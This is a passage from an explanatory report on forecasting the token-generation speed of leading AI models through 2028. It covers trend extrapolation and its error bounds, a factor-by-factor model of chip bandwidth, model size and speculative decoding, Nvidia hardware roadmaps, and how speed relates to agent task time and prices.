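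The forecaster also needs to specify the effort setting, the prompt length, the tokenizer and when timing starts. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra ran at 58 tokens per second under Artificial Analysis' old definition of speed and 49 under the new one. That gap is about as large as the two-year gain in the worked forecast below.

The example starts from 60 tokens per second, a round number between Astra's 45 to 49 under the new definition and the three top models' 79 to 97 under the old one. A real forecast should start from a speed measured the same way as the speed that will be used to judge the forecast.

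### Extrapolating a measured series

The simplest method is to assume that speeds will keep growing at their past average rate. The forecast depends heavily on where the series begins. Each row below uses a series ending with GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and applies its average growth rate for two years to a starting speed of 60 tokens per second.

| First model in the series | Speed multiplies each year by | Forecast for December 2028 |
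|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 1.7–1.9 | 173–217 tokens/s |
| GPT-4-1106-preview, November 2023 | 1.05–1.17 | 66–82 tokens/s |
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | 0.60–0.88 | 22–47 tokens/s |

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such extrapolations should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value instead of from a line fitted through the whole series. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the data and τ the number of years ahead, then

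expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The typical two-year error is 2.4 times K with five yearly changes and 1.6 times K with twenty.

Yearly speeds from 2023 to 2026 provide only three changes. At m = 3 the formula divides by zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. Suppose instead that there were five changes, with yearly shocks of 0.5 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.65. (GPT-4-1106-preview slowed by more than that after its release.) The typical error over two years would then be a factor of 3.3 in either direction. If the forecast were that speed would stay at 60 tokens per second, the typical range would be about 18 to 196.

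### How well technology extrapolations have done

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. For each technology and year, they used the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to milk. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for part of one year's shock carrying over into the next. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

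This record is encouraging for forecasts of costs that have fallen steadily for a long time. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The speed of the leading models since the end of 2024 has probably not risen clearly enough to meet a similar standard.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across their sample, the typical yearly shock was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, with both measured in logarithms. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, and its typical shock was also about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 2.3-fold a year, the fastest in the sample, with a typical shock of a factor of 2.3.

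A forecast of serving speed based on the number of tokens served may not be much better than one based on the date, and would probably have many of the same errors. It would apply Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's-law forecasts with forecasts based on the date and found that their errors were highly correlated, even though the Wright's-law forecasts used later production figures that a real forecaster would not have had.

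Expert forecasts can also be wrong. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside extrapolation, since experts may know about changes that don't yet appear in the data.

### Multiplying separate factors

The second method forecasts each cause of a change in speed and multiplies the results:

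future speed = current speed × effect of model size × hardware gain × gain in tokens per pass × change in operating point

The example assumes that the operating point, the provider's position on the speed-cost frontier, stays the same. The other inputs are also illustrative:

- Models have four times as many active parameters (the ones used for each token), which halves speed under the square-root rule.
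- Two chip generations each add 25%, for a factor of 1.25², or 1.56.
- Better speculative decoding gives 1.5 times as many tokens per pass.

The combined multiplier is 0.5 × 1.56 × 1.5, or 1.17, which raises the speed from 60 tokens per second to about 70. The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are guesses, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

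| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in active parameters | 4× | 1× to 16× | 141 to 35 tokens/s |
| Hardware gain | 1.56× | 1.2× to 2× | 54 to 90 tokens/s |
| Tokens per pass | 1.5× | 1× to 2.25× | 47 to 105 tokens/s |
| Operating point | 1× | 0.67× to 1.5× | 47 to 105 tokens/s |

Model size affects the forecast most because its range is so wide. But a 1% change in model size affects speed less than a 1% change in the number of tokens per pass, because speed changes only with the square root of size.

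The factor of 1.5 for tokens per pass is probably too high. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, four-token drafts gave about 3.4 tokens per pass. Raising that 1.5-fold, to 5.1, would require eight-token drafts and an acceptance rate of 85% instead of 80%. If drafting time per token stays the same, the longer drafts slow every pass, so speed rises only 1.3-fold. Using 1.3 instead of 1.5 would reduce the overall gain from 17% to 2%.

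### Roadmaps for memory and chip links

Nvidia publishes the memory bandwidth of its chips years ahead, so a forecaster can replace the 25% per generation with a figure for the actual chips. Under Erdil's cube-root rule, doubling the bandwidth multiplies the speed by 1.26. The Blackwell-generation B300 reads memory at 8 terabytes per second. Nvidia has given three different bandwidth figures for the B300's successor, Rubin.

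| Source | Rubin's memory bandwidth | Implied speed gain over the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 roadmap | 13 TB/s | 18% |
| June 2026 datasheet | 22 TB/s | 40% |
| Later specification | 19.2 TB/s | 34% |

The first figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Nvidia labelled the second preliminary and now gives the third on its product page. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the reduction at the end of October. The bandwidth of the links between chips also fell, from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. The 2025 roadmap's figure for memory bandwidth was about a third too low, but taking the cube root reduces that to an error of about 12% in speed.

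The next chip is Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia planned for 2027. Converge Digest gives a bandwidth of 4.6 petabytes per second for a full rack, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists 144 chip packages in the new Kyber rack, so each package gets 32 terabytes per second. That is four times the B300's bandwidth, and the cube root of four is 1.59. The hardware factor from the roadmap is therefore close to the 1.56 from two generations at 25% each.

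It is less certain that this hardware will be in wide use by December 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays a SemiAnalysis finding that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the rack. Nvidia denied this and said its roadmap had not changed, according to *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (TechNews, 2026). If most services still run on Rubin at the end of 2028, the hardware factor is 1.34 and the forecast falls to 60 tokens per second, with no gain.

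A memory shortage could also change the chip. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory because supply for 2027 was in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* puts the smallest version at 192 gigabytes, compared with 1 terabyte in the March roadmap, and says that some designs return to the older HBM4 memory. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of twelve memory layers to eight. Shorter stacks hold less, but their bandwidth depends mainly on the connection to the processor, so this change might make long texts more expensive to serve without slowing short ones much. Using older memory would probably reduce speed.

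Nvidia's specifications give the bandwidth of the links between chips but omit the most useful number, their delay. In Erdil's model, halving the delay of each exchange between chips multiplies maximum speed by about 1.59, as much as quadrupling memory bandwidth does. Ibarra and colleagues report that Blackwell's delay is several times that of Google's and Amazon's chips, and that Rubin reduces it by needing fewer back-and-forth messages, but they don't say by how much. A forecaster could wait for tests of Rubin's exchange times or use a wide range that includes the possibility of no improvement.

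Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra, should appear in 2028 with stacked processors, custom memory and optical links that could join up to 1,152 packages. It will probably come too late to matter much in a forecast for December 2028. Ibarra and colleagues expect that engineers will have to rewrite much of their software for it, whereas Rubin can run programs written for Blackwell. New chips with immature software can be very slow at first, as AMD's MI355X was on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

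### Estimating model size

For closed models, a forecaster has to estimate model size from training computation. If computation grows 16-fold in two years, the Chinchilla rule gives a model four times as large, which is the central value above. If the developer has no more text to add and uses all the extra computation to enlarge the model, the model grows 16-fold. Training on the same text several times would give growth between fourfold and 16-fold.

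The company may also choose a smaller model than its training budget allows, because smaller models cost less to serve. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-4. In Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, the models that do the research shrink fivefold during 2027. The lowest plausible value is therefore far below the table's lower limit of no growth.

Even a correct parameter count leaves the speed uncertain. In Erdil's approximation, the time per token is proportional to the number of layers times the model's width to the power of two-thirds. Quadrupling the parameters therefore cuts speed by 37% if the developer doubles the width of every layer, but by 75% if the developer quadruples the number of layers. The square-root rule predicts a 50% cut, which assumes a typical mix of added width and added layers.

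A model's design can matter as much as its size. Google's PaLM models ran the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer at the same time, which can reduce the exchanges between chips from four per layer to two. By Erdil's approximation, this makes text generation up to 1.59 times as fast, about the gain from two generations of chips.

The rule also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, because the chips read nearly all of the experts when the batch is large. If a company quadruples a model's active parameters and also makes the model much sparser, the total parameter count could grow far more than fourfold, and the halving in the example would be too optimistic.

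### Ranges and correlated inputs

Multiplying all the lowest values in the table gives about 12 tokens per second, and multiplying all the highest gives about 400. That range is too wide if the inputs are independent, because they are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. The usual method is to convert each range to logarithms, square the half-widths, add the squares and take the square root. For model size, the half-width is ln 2, or 0.69, because the range runs from half to twice the central speed. The half-widths for hardware, tokens per pass and operating point are about 0.26, 0.41 and 0.41. The combined half-width is 0.94, or a factor of 2.5 above or below the central speed, which gives the range from 28 to 180 tokens per second.

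Several of the inputs are probably correlated. Companies tend to train larger models when better chips make them affordable, so a large speed gain from hardware may come with a large loss from model size. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two effects on speed, the range narrows to 31 to 162. The possibility of a chip shortage widens the range, because a shortage would both delay new hardware and push providers towards large batches to serve more customers with each chip. If hardware and operating point moved exactly together, the range would widen to 25 to 199. Large batches also leave less spare arithmetic for speculative decoding, which would widen the range further.

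A simulation is easier when there are more inputs or their ranges are lopsided. A program draws a value for every input, respecting the correlations between inputs, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this several thousand times, and the forecaster takes the median and range of the results.

### Testing the method on 2023

A forecaster in April 2023 would have started with GPT-4's speed of 8 tokens per second. If they had expected models four times as large by the end of 2024 (a factor of 0.5), one new chip generation (1.25) and 1.5 times as many tokens per pass (1.5), they would have forecast 8 × 0.5 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 7.5 tokens per second. In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and GPT-4o at 100 to 150, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 8 to 20.

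Extrapolation would have erred in the other direction. GPT-4's speed rose by about half between April and June 2023, to 12 tokens per second. If it had kept growing by half every two months, it would have reached about 460 tokens per second 18 months later.

The first forecast failed largely because it expected models to grow when they probably shrank. Replacing fourfold growth with Erdil's estimate of a ninefold reduction raises the forecast to 45 tokens per second, much closer to the measured speeds. But Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size partly from its speed, so this only weakly supports the method. Open models allow a better test because their sizes are public. Based on a service that ran Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second, the square-root rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the leading services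 on Nvidia chips in 2024. This comparison tests the effect of size at a single date, but not the forecasts of future size.

One failed hindcast isn't enough to establish how wide the range should be, but it suggests that 28 to 180 is too narrow, because dividing and multiplying 7.5 by 2.5 would have given a range that ended at 19.

### Allowing for breaks in the trend

Some changes do not fit into a range around the central forecast. If a leading company moved its standard service to chips with fast on-chip memory, speed could jump severalfold at once. Such a move is realistic, because Nvidia's roadmap now includes a Groq processor for each year from 2026 to 2028.

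A forecast is clearer if it treats such a break as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the strongest model's standard service runs at 400 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia claims for its Groq rack on trillion-parameter models. Otherwise, the earlier forecast applies. The median of the combined forecast is only slightly higher, at 78 tokens per second instead of 70, but the top of the 80% range rises from 180 to 400.

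The forecast is for speed "at its standard price", so fast chips could become common in premium services without changing the forecast speed. Nvidia's projections for the Groq rack include customer tiers priced at $45 and $150, presumably per million tokens, compared with $3 and $6 for ordinary tiers.

### From tokens per second to a finished task

For an agent that calls a model several times, the waiting time is roughly

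time per task = calls × time to first token + tokens written / speed + time spent waiting for tools

Suppose a task requires 20 model calls, each with a 2-second initial wait, and involves generating 12,000 tokens in total and running tests for 2 minutes. At 60 tokens per second, the task takes 40 + 200 + 120 seconds, or 6 minutes. At 70 tokens per second, it takes about 5.5 minutes, so generating tokens 17% faster shortens the task by only 8%.

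If the 2028 model writes 20,000 tokens for the same task, the total rises to about 7.4 minutes, nearly a quarter longer than with the older model, even though the newer one generates text faster. With the other delays unchanged, the newer model saves time only if it writes fewer than about 14,000 tokens. A forecast of task time therefore also needs a forecast of answer length, which may have a wider range than the forecast of speed. Nvidia says that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as older AI applications, though this compares different kinds of work.

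### Why a price trend is not a speed forecast

If new chips produce twice as many tokens at the same speed per user, a provider can halve the price. It could instead keep the old price and either generate each user's text about 60% faster, based on the average slope in the InferenceX example, or serve a model with about twice as many active parameters. Smaller margins or shorter reasoning can also lower the price of a fixed level of performance, but neither raises tokens per second.

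Nvidia projects that Rubin will produce tokens on the model Kimi K2 Thinking at a tenth of the GB200's cost. A provider that used part of this gain to increase speed would have less room to cut prices. In CoreWeave's test of a Rubin rack, raising speed from 300 to 350 tokens per second per user reduced output per megawatt by 27%, from 96,446 to 70,703 tokens per second. That 17% increase in speed is the same as in the worked forecast.

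Price extrapolations are very uncertain even as forecasts of price. At Roodman and Bye's average rate of 13-fold a year, the price of a given score falls 169-fold in two years. At 4.7-fold a year, their rate for performance levels that models reached two years earlier, it falls 22-fold. A task that costs $1 today would then cost 0.6 cents at the first rate and 4.5 cents at the second.

Farmer and Lafond's results suggest a still wider range. A 13-fold annual fall is far faster than any in their sample, and their two fitted curves, extended that far, give yearly shocks of about 1.0 and 2.0 in logarithms. Even with the smaller shock, a typical two-year forecast would be off by a factor of four in either direction, so a forecast 169-fold fall could turn out to be anywhere from about 40-fold to 700-fold.
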